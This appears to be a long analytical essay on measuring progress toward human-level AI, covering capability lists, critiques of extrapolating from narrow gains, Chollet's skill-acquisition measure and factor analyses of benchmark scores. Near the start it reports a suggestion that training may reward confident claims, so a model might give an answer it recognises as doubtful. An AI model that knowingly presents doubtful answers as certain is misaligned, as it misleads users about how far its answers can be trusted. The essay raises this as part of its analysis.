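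The evidence on introspection is less encouraging. McCarthy thought introspection mattered at least for judging how well one is using one's thinking time, and Khoja and Hiscott note that GPT-5 sometimes reasons at length about simple tasks. GPT-5 also gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts in which declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers far less often. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats confident mistakes as a sign that models are poor at judging the limits of their knowledge. But it adds that training may reward confident claims, in which case a model might recognise that an answer is doubtful and still give it.

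The last of the seven items is reasoning about action, which includes three long-standing puzzles. A robot moving a cup should not need a list of everything that stays the same (the frame problem). A travel agent does not remind customers to wear clothes to the airport, although they can't fly without them (the qualification problem). An action can have side effects: moving a table also moves the cup on it (the ramification problem). Today's AI agents do not need an explicit rule for each of these, but their results on practical work are uneven. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the commentator 吴 (2026) gives Astra's scores as 97.6 per cent on very hard mathematics, 72.6 per cent on operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on a test closer to real office workflows.

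吴 thinks that Astra does well when the rules are clear and somebody can check the answer, but often fails when a job is long and its aim is vague. McCarthy drew a similar contrast in the late 1990s. Scores on different tests are not strictly comparable, since the office test may just be harder, but there are similar stories from outside the tests. 虎嗅网 mentions an AI running a small shop in San Francisco that fell behind on rent, approved leave requests too readily, and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. Many new shops lose money, but these mistakes suggest that the AI had trouble seeing what mattered.

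McCarthy thought that the biggest gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb for deciding what to try first. The gap was hidden because computers were millions of times faster. In 1959 he had proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by giving it advice, including on how to search. Almost 40 years later, he admitted that neither he nor anyone else had been able to make a start on expressing such advice. Users now give this advice to language models in plain English. In 2004 he set the goal of programs that search no more than people do. By one measure Astra has reached that goal, because it used fewer actions than the median person on ARC-AGI-3, but this measure leaves out the computing it does between actions.

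### Where the abilities came from

Almost none of this came from the research programme McCarthy had in mind. Developers trained very large neural networks to predict text, using the Transformer, a design from translation research, and then trained them further. They did not write down the facts about glass bottles or build a formal theory of contexts. McCarthy (2004) was probably right that more hand-written facts would not be enough, but his similar doubt about bigger neural networks looks much less justified now.

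Targeted work contributed to some of the gains. Khoja and Hiscott count OpenAI's first reasoning models, in 2024, as a breakthrough in their own right. ARC Prize designed its tests to expose weaknesses in learning on the spot, which gave developers something definite to work on. In both cases, though, people improved the ability by training and testing neural networks, without relying on a nonmonotonic logic.

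The same thing happened with master-level Go, one of two abilities that McCarthy used in his 2005 manifesto as examples of what AI still lacked. He had explained in 2004 why Go programs were much weaker than chess programs. A Go player has to divide the board into separate fights, analyse each one and work out how they interact, and researchers had hardly started on this. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its developers had combined search with neural networks trained on human games and self-play to choose moves and judge positions. They worked directly on Go without first producing the theory of separate fights that McCarthy thought was missing.

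His other example, learning science from the Internet, has been only partly achieved. Hendrycks and colleagues already gave GPT-4 full marks for general science, after training that included a great deal of text from the web. McCarthy had asked in 2004 what must be built into an AI system before it can learn from books, and surprisingly little turned out to be needed if the system can read enough of them. However, engineers have to run the training, and Khoja and Hiscott point out that the model stops learning once it is over. A model can look up a new paper and use it in a conversation, but it has to look it up again in the next one.

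### Other lists

The earliest well-known list is in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which McCarthy wrote in 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. It has seven topics: programming computers to imitate the brain's higher functions, getting them to use language, arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, measuring how much calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the role of randomness in creativity. Current models can use language and form abstractions, and they do both with artificial neurons. The proposal listed artificial neurons as only one of the seven topics and did not suggest that they would become the main method for two of the others. It also played down the need for bigger computers and attributed slow progress mainly to people's inability to write good enough programs, but later progress depended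 heavily on much more computing power.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) drew up a broader list in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Their roadmap, which grew out of a 2009 workshop, has 14 areas of ability, including emotion and motivation, each divided into smaller parts. They also proposed seven scenarios for testing a system. In one, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee the way the householder likes it. In another, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen, by experimenting with the controls. ARC-AGI-3 is quite similar, although the 2012 scenario was meant to extend to modern three-dimensional games with sound.

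Adams and colleagues deliberately did not put the abilities in order. They wrote that deep learning researchers often assumed a system should learn to see and move before it learned to talk and reason, while those who favoured logic found it more natural to start with language and reasoning. Any single order would have favoured one camp. That caution looks wise now, because language models are deep learning systems but learned language before images, which is closer to the order that Adams and colleagues associated with logic.

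The roadmap included a rough way to judge progress. A system that did well in half of the areas, across several scenarios, would show very substantial progress, and one that did well in 90 per cent would be close to human-level AI. Adams and colleagues did not claim this measure was precise, and they acknowledged that someone could pass a long list of tasks by bundling a separate program for each. They preferred broad families of tasks, partly to discourage this.

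Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from psychology instead of drawing up their own. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
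| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can quietly narrow a borrowed list after seeing which tests a system passes. But the list doesn't show which gap to work on first. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the list treats intelligence as a flat checklist, where a system earns 9 points for scoring 90 per cent on speed even if it cannot remember anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total score can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

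The choice of average also affects the priorities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one score near zero pulls the result close to zero. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 per cent on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average is 43.8, while the geometric mean is 1.9 (after replacing the zero with a tiny positive number). Ten extra points on any part raise the ordinary average equally, but the geometric mean gives researchers much more reason to work on the part that scored zero.

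Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have scored any newer models, as their website gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects that GPT-5.4 would do better with the right software around it, especially on memory, but he did not run the tests. Some evidence on memory comes from *Beyond Recall* (2026), which puts published results for memory systems at 68 to 85 per cent on LongMemEval, a test of whether a system can answer questions about things a user said in earlier sessions.

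Researchers disagree about whether long context windows and search tools should count when a system is tested. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions" that hide a weakness by leaning on a strength. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, would rather test the whole system, built-in tools included, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and people use them together. The second approach seems fairer, since human-level AI is defined by what it can do. But LongMemEval only tests whether a system can find facts it has already been told. A new employee is also expected to get better at the job within a week, and a high score doesn't show that an AI system can do that.

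DeepMind's own list, published in March 2026, has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement, for example), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system private tests of each faculty, giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculating the percentage of those people the system beats.

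Burnell and colleagues have not yet published such results for a real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. Few good tests existed for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so they launched a public competition to create some. McCarthy put introspection on his list in the late 1990s, and nearly thirty years later researchers still had no good way to measure how much of it a machine has.

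Shorter lists overlap considerably. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes Hassabis naming reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to form new hypotheses. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also lists hierarchical planning, along with continual learning (learning that carries on after training), learning from video, learning from few examples, generalisation and reliability. To show how much data some systems need, Bouchard cites DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the computer game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games and then 60,000 years of play against itself.

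People who agree on which problems are unsolved can still disagree completely about how much work is left on them. Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. One reader disagreed and offered to bet that people would find a 2025 model's videos more realistic than a 2023 model's. Another pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on an earlier ARC test. The "no progress" claim was too strong even then, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it much harder to defend.

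### Naming abilities and choosing methods

McCarthy's list has held up well as a description of what AI lacked, but it was much less useful as a guide to filling those gaps. He believed the best AI results up to then had come from using and extending mathematical logic, and he expected to extend it further.

A list of missing abilities helps researchers estimate whether human-level AI will need an ability, but it hardly helps them estimate whether a particular method of providing that ability will be used. Confusing the two would distort the previous section's score, s × n / c, where n is the chance that human-level AI needs what a project would produce. In 1998 a researcher might have been 95 per cent sure that human-level AI would need nonmonotonic reasoning. But a project on circumscription would produce only one method of doing it. If that method had a one in ten chance of being the one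 that human-level AI ended up using, n was 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095. Using 0.95 instead would have overrated the project tenfold.

McCarthy's defenders can reply that a target is only supposed to identify what is missing. McCarthy himself said that the problems on his list would apply to any approach, and he doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for each one. In his slides, he even allowed that neural networks should work eventually if researchers took a more general approach, and that a learning system might reach human level without anyone understanding how to represent what it knew. This is a good reply, because no list in the field's history would pass if it also had to predict the winning method.

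However, some of the subproblems were too obvious for naming them to deserve much credit. A list of "memory, reasoning and perception" is bound to be right, because people have all three. McCarthy's better items were more specific. He said programs would be brittle until they could decide for themselves what was relevant, and the office tests suggest this is still a problem.

His seven items also omit long-term memory, the gap that now gets the most attention. A logic program stores a fact by adding a sentence to a file, so logic researchers had little reason to list memory as a problem. It became one when the field switched to neural networks that stop learning after training. McCarthy came closer in 2004, when he required a system to revise its concepts without human help, and the 2012 roadmap explicitly includes "incremental, online learning". Researchers have to redo the list when their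 method changes, because what is missing depends partly on the method.

Even a correctly named subproblem can suggest the wrong cause. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture-based IQ test, models did worse than most people, which looks like poor reasoning. When researchers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models probably had more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them. Researchers could tell from the goal of human-level AI that something was wrong, but they needed an experiment on an existing system to find the likely cause.

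Khoja and Hiscott go further than most and estimate how hard each remaining gap will be to close. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough and ordinary engineering will be enough for the rest. They base several of those other estimates on a trend. In a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for people. Henning points out in *Continual Learning* that there was no trend for continual learning, because the score had stayed at zero. Calling it one breakthrough away is therefore close to a guess. Khoja also helped to write the definition they use.

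The AI companies may not have needed a list to find this gap. Khoja and Hiscott quote the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic discussing memory or continual learning in August 2025, two months before Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores. Customers had probably also noticed that chatbots forget things. Agreeing on the gap has not settled how to close it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, while other developers store past conversations and search them when needed. Knowing only that human-level AI needs a memory gives researchers no reason to prefer either approach.

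## Why might progress on one task not be progress toward general intelligence?

McCarthy wanted researchers to measure their work by how far it advances human-level AI, but they can usually show only a better score on one task. Until somebody finds an effect on other tasks, this is only a local gain, and critics have argued since the 1960s that many local gains do not lead to general intelligence. They give several different reasons, and evidence against one may not affect the others.

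### The fallacy of the first step

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. He later came to distrust the optimism about the field and named the mistake behind it "the fallacy of the first step". People who see a computer do something for the first time tend to assume that it only needs time to do it well. But as Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) retells his argument, getting from nothing to a bad performance is usually much easier than getting from bad to good.

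Bar-Hillel's *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) describes how this happened in his own field. By 1952, a method that was little more than a Russian-English dictionary could produce text that a subject expert could usually understand with some effort. Researchers then solved thousands of smaller problems, but by one estimate, people still took about four times as long to read a machine translation as a human one.

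Bar-Hillel thought machine translation systems lacked the necessary knowledge. In the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", a physicist can usually tell whether the protons are slow too, but the rules of grammar don't determine this. Bar-Hillel (1959) called it a prejudice to think that enough surrounding text would fix the meaning of an ambiguous word. He concluded that fully automating translation was "wholly utopian", and more than thirty years later Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, still agreed with him.

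Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes background knowledge, but wrong that computers could never have it. Neural networks trained on huge amounts of text now routinely handle phrases like this. He allowed that a radical change of approach might restart progress in the field. That change turned out to be a form of machine learning, which he had dismissed as premature at best.

Bar-Hillel's chess example shows the sound part of the argument more clearly. In October 1967 he planned to tell a conference that a program might play six or seven good opening moves and be unable to play the rest of the game. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT described a program by Richard Greenblatt that supposedly played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong, and later went to MIT to play the program. It followed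 the standard openings, answering within a second or so. On the tenth move he deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half and then made a terrible reply.

The good opening moves came from the book, so they gave no reason to expect good moves once the book ended. Anyone who extrapolates from a success needs some idea of what produced it and why that should keep working.

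A long trend can also be a reason to expect further progress. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Six years at that rate is about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, much more than a first step. But most of the tasks are in software and research engineering, so the trend is much weaker evidence about whether an AI will learn to run a shop.

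Some of the figures also go against Bar-Hillel's rule of thumb. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI systems gained 67.3 percentage points in one year. They must have started below 33 per cent and finished above 67, which means they went from bad to fairly good in that year. Self-driving cars fit his rule better. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls a 2016 headline predicting 10 million of them by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some American cities, but in far smaller numbers.

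### Could there be no progress at all?

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whose early forecasts held up well, found the same pattern of early success followed by unexpected trouble in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition (*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, 1965). Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented a chess program in 1958, and within a year other academics were saying that machines could play a good game. In October 1960 the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. That same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrote that hardly any expert doubted machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but no machine had done so by then.

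This was a fair warning. But Dreyfus also concluded that ordinary computers could manage only two of four kinds of intelligent activity. He thought the other two would have to wait for a completely different sort of computer, and the human brain was the only known example. By 2012 he saw no reason to believe that the field was making progress towards AI, or that AI was possible. Mitchell quotes a comparison Dreyfus borrowed from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened claims of such progress to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

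Papert (1968) replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that when Dreyfus could not imagine how an algorithm would do something, Dreyfus took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. A reviewer of Dreyfus's work in The New York Review of Books thought that the part of his case about old boasts and disappointments mattered less and less, and that his general argument was the important part. The reviewer also mentioned that a chess program called MacHack had since beaten Dreyfus.

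Dreyfus's general argument has held up less well than the history. He listed tolerance of ambiguity among the human abilities that digital computers could not have, but language models running on digital chips now show it when they translate text. His defenders can fairly say that he was attacking the idea of writing intelligence down as rules, which is not how language models were built. But he also said that the field would need a different kind of computer, and it did not need one to build systems that tolerate ambiguity.

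It is hard to see what could have changed his mind in 2012, because someone who thinks AI may be impossible can dismiss any success as climbing a taller tree. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a version of this argument that could turn out false. He compares current AI to aeroplanes and human-level AI to the moon. Aeroplanes changed the world and kept improving, but engineers had to invent rockets to reach the moon. Brooks predicts that a hundred years of improvements to the basic design of today's AI will not be enough to reach human level.

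Since Brooks wrote around 2020, developers have made very large gains with models of broadly the same design by training them more and in new ways. This counts against his argument to some extent, although building models that keep learning after training may still require a fundamentally different design.

Even if he is right about the design, work on the old one might not be wasted. He accepts that aeroplanes and rockets share some technology. A reader commented that there is not much between the Earth and the moon, but there may be plenty of useful partial minds between current AI and human-level AI, which the comparison leaves out. Research on a narrow task can also produce methods that people later use for broader ones. The Transformer, for example, came out of work on translation, the field that Bar-Hillel thought had reached an impasse.

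### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Someone who plays chess very well is probably good at learning, because nobody is born knowing how to play, but the same reasoning fails for a machine. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can make a machine reach almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data.

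In 1973, Newell listed the abilities people need to play chess, including planning and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a champion chess program would need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without most of them, and Chollet points out that neither the program nor what its makers had learned was much use beyond similar board games.

OpenAI instead relied on data to produce skill, training a system called Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2. Five beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet also imagines an extreme case, a program that stores a good response to every situation it has seen and responds to a new situation with the response stored for the most similar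 one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without getting any better at learning the next one.

He therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. For a single task, the outline of his formula is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He defines these terms relative to the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information in training, summed over all the lessons and divided by the length of that program. Information that a slow learner fails to take in counts again the next time it comes up. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that would still be missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if the test needs nothing beyond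 these two.

Suppose the shortest good solution is 100 bits long. Systems A and B each start with 20 of those bits, and both end up scoring 90 per cent on the same test. Each lesson contains 8 bits that they lack. A learns each lesson the first time and needs ten lessons, so its experience is 10 × 8 / 100 = 0.8. B must see each lesson ten times and needs 100 showings, so its experience is 100 × 8 / 100 = 8. A programmer has typed the whole solution into a third system, C.

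| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| B, slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.055 |
| C, solution built in | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank all three equal. Chollet's formula scores A about eight times higher than B and gives C zero, because C never faced anything new. The full version averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, and gives more weight to the tasks that people value. Nobody can calculate it exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet's practical substitute was the original ARC test, which gives about three worked examples of each unfamiliar puzzle, so developers can't get a high score simply by using more data.

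A language model's score on this measure depends partly on when we start counting its experience. If we start with the untrained network, its experience includes all the relevant text it had to see repeatedly. If we start with the trained model, whatever it already knows about the new task counts as priors, and unrelated knowledge barely counts against it. By the second count, a model that learned an unfamiliar game in a few attempts could score very well, even though it had read more than anyone could in a lifetime. In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems generalised only to situations close to their training data. He accepted that researchers might later show otherwise, but said that beating people at a video game with unlimited data would not show this.

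Skill still matters under this argument. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it, and Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition. If B could eventually learn everything people do, it would be human-level AI under the definition used here, though expensive to train. Chollet argues that we can't tell from a score of 90 per cent on one known task whether a system is more like A or C.

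### Parts that only work together

The opposite worry is that a project could be most of the way to human-level AI and have almost no results to show. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagine that human-level AI needs ten components. In their example, a system with eight of them is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.

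They don't offer a formula, but we can illustrate the idea by treating overall ability as the quality of each of the ten components multiplied together. If every component is 50 per cent as good as it needs to be, overall ability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is only 35 per cent. Researchers could therefore make most of the needed improvements to the components before overall ability rose much.

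Goertzel and Wigmore also assume that, for any single task, somebody can build a simple program that beats the unfinished general system. They admit that this second assumption is much stronger than the first. It is plausible if parts that have to cooperate are harder to build than parts that work alone, which they say was their experience with their own system, OpenCog. A narrow program would then win every test until the general system was nearly complete.

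The argument conveniently excuses OpenCog's lack of results. Its proponents say that this is not their motive, that they would love to have a good test, and that they have proved nothing. They advise against worrying much about impressive results along the way. But a hopeless project would also have none, so a funder who took this advice would need some other way to tell a promising project from a hopeless one.

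Current models don't fit the strong version well. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics even though it could not store long-term memories. People now use one general model for translation, summarising and programming, which used to need separate programs. Narrow systems still win sometimes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that a specialised entry had the best result in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, at around 24 per cent. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* has since reported roughly 70 and 85 per cent on ARC-AGI for two general models.

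It seems more plausible that ability can depend heavily on small details of how the parts fit together, which is a weaker idea. For example, Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the adapter that preserved its reasoning. Someone who had seen only its score without the adapter would have underestimated the model's ability.

It is also hard to know which research deserves credit for a result. Laird, Wray and colleagues point out in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* that when many abilities interact, researchers often can't tell which part of a system produced a particular behaviour. A good score may also come from knowledge that engineers put in by hand. Laird and colleagues suggest adding, removing or changing one component at a time, and measuring how much extra training or re-engineering a system needs before it can do a new task.

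### Is there a continuum from narrow to general?

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists as her first fallacy the idea that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, describes this as the belief that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works in every domain. She thinks people make this mistake whenever a machine does something amazing. Like Dreyfus, she sees common sense as the obstacle they overlook.

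She adds that test scores can be misleading because a network may learn a statistical shortcut that gives the right answers without learning the skill the test is named after. A model can beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark and still understand text much less well than they do.

Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people had called first steps toward general intelligence: Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. Five years later, GPT-3 looks like a real first step, since OpenAI built much more general models by developing the same approach, while Deep Blue's methods had little use outside board games. Even at the time, Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-3 could at least attempt many tasks that nobody had built it for. Common sense has also turned out to be less of a barrier than Mitchell expected, at least in writing, where GPT-4 got full marks for it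 two years after her paper.

Chollet agrees with her about Deep Blue, but he thinks there is a spectrum. A system's place on it depends on how far the system can go beyond what it and its developers have prepared for, not on how well it plays any one game. On this view, a modest score on an unfamiliar task can be more progress than winning a world championship.

Some researchers reply that certain tasks can't be done well without general ability, so success at any one of them would be enough to show it. Newell's expectations about chess are a reason to be careful about this claim. Goertzel and Wigmore discuss several candidate tasks, including Wozniak's coffee test and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Each seems to some researchers to require general intelligence, while others suspect that a narrow program could pass it. Goertzel and Wigmore think the only way to find out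 is for many people to try very hard for a long time. The evidence from translation is mixed so far, because specialised systems became quite good at it but could do little else.

A more convincing reply is to test systems on many tasks. In an email discussion of Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Russell Wallace argued that a test should combine many different tasks because passing a single one is little evidence of what else a system can do. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) go further in *On the Measure of a Model*, arguing that evaluators can drop the idea of intelligence and just measure how broadly and reliably a system performs. They argue that using n tasks instead of one shrinks the bound on how far measured performance can stray from performance on related new tasks by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would make it about ten times tighter.

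That result assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones we care about. People who build benchmarks tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, and success on a hundred of those may be poor evidence of how well a system would do a job with a vague aim. When Tim Tyler suggested in the same email discussion that a machine could generate lots of tests, Goertzel pointed out that the weight given to each test affects which system scores highest, so somebody still has to decide which tests matter most.

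An average can also hide how a system fails. Dhar and colleagues compare two systems with the same average, one of which fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They measure generality as 1/S, where S is how widely a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. This measure makes sense only alongside a measure of how much the system can do, because a program that solved only the very easiest problems would have a tiny S and so look extremely general.

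### What would count against each argument?

All of these arguments can be turned into predictions, apart from the one that Dreyfus ended up with.

| Argument | What to measure | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel: the first step is the easy one | Time from first success to reliable success, over many tasks | Usually longer than the time to first success | Usually shorter |
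| Brooks: the basic design is wrong | What more work on the current design achieves | The main gaps stay open | The gaps close without a new design |
| Chollet: skill can be bought | Training needed for an unfamiliar task, before and after a gain elsewhere | No change | Less training for the same skill |
| Goertzel and Wigmore: parts pay off together | Scores on many tasks as developers add components | Little change, then a sudden jump | Steady gains with each component |
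| Mitchell: narrow gains stay narrow | Scores on tasks the developers did not work on | No change | Gains on most of them |

Chollet's and Mitchell's tests are easy to confuse. If a company collects training data for a thousand different tasks, its model may improve on all of them without learning new tasks any faster. That would not count as progress under Chollet's test, and Mitchell's test would not apply, because the company had worked on every task. Applying either test requires knowing what the model was trained on, which companies often don't disclose.

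*What General Intelligence Requires* predicts that progress in connecting words to the things they stand for will not carry over to reasoning about causes. It also predicts that no single design advance will bring proportional gains, within one generation of models, on both tasks that need a body and tasks that don't. If the first prediction is right, a funder who wants an AI that understands causes will have to pay for that research separately.

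## What do the data say about benchmark gains and general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on about 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the models are in the same order on both and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, the median was 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

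These correlations compare different models with each other. They don't show whether improving one model at one task also improves it at others, which is what a researcher choosing between projects wants to know. For the same reason, they are weaker evidence than they first appear against critics like Mitchell, who think that narrow gains stay narrow.

### Finding a general factor

Researchers often summarise the correlations with principal component analysis, which finds the single number per model that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. The following example uses four invented models and three benchmarks.

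| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | −1.82 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 45 | −1.28 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 55 | 1.28 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 60 | 1.82 |

To put the benchmarks on one scale, we subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the total variance is 3. Next we find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across the models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights are 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for each of the other two. The resulting sums, shown in the last column, have a variance of 2.47, so the first component explains 2.47 / 3, or 82 per cent, of the total variance.

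If the three benchmarks had been unrelated, no single number could have explained more than a third. In general, when K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

so twelve benchmarks with correlations of 0.79 would give about 81 per cent.

A share of 82 per cent means only that one number per model accounts for most of the differences between these models on these tests. It does not mean that 82 per cent of any gain will spread to other tasks.

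Several recent studies have done this with real scores. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found the largest share, but from only 19 models. It also cites a much bigger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered the most benchmarks.

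| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | 39 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual figure for people taking varied mental tests at 40 to 60 per cent. The comparison does not show that language models have more general intelligence than people, because a set of models that runs from very weak to very strong will produce high correlations, as would a group of test-takers that included both toddlers and professors. Krakauer adds that the models learned from overlapping text and that their developers worked to do well on many of the benchmarks.

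Researchers do not agree that there is just one factor. Zhu mentions a 2023 study that found three factors across 29 models and a 2026 study that found eight across 60. Zhu explains that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are too small to keep.

Epoch AI has built a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. It assumes that a model's score rises roughly in line with its ability, except where the benchmark is far too easy or too hard. Model X, which has taken only an old test, can then be compared with model Y, which has taken only a new one, if other models have taken both, because their scores show how much harder the new test is.

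The scale is better for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. A ranking may be enough for McCarthy, who wanted comparisons more than distances.

### One ability, or many trained together?

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to produce high correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

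Zhu tried to remove this effect by estimating how much of each score the release date predicted and analysing what was left. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With 96 models the estimate is very rough, and the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points. Kearns (2026) made a similar adjustment for model size in an older set of models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Zhu reports that the average correlation between test items there fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Age and size therefore explain part of the pattern, but probably not all. We should also be careful about adjusting for age, because newer models really are better.

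What remains could still have two different causes. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

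The difference matters a lot for McCarthy's standard. In the deep world, researchers could work on whichever task was easiest to measure and expect general ability to follow, but in the contingent world they would have to work on each improvement separately.

Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and very hard maths. The top five were all Claude models, while GPT-5 was at the other end. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. More recent rankings may differ.

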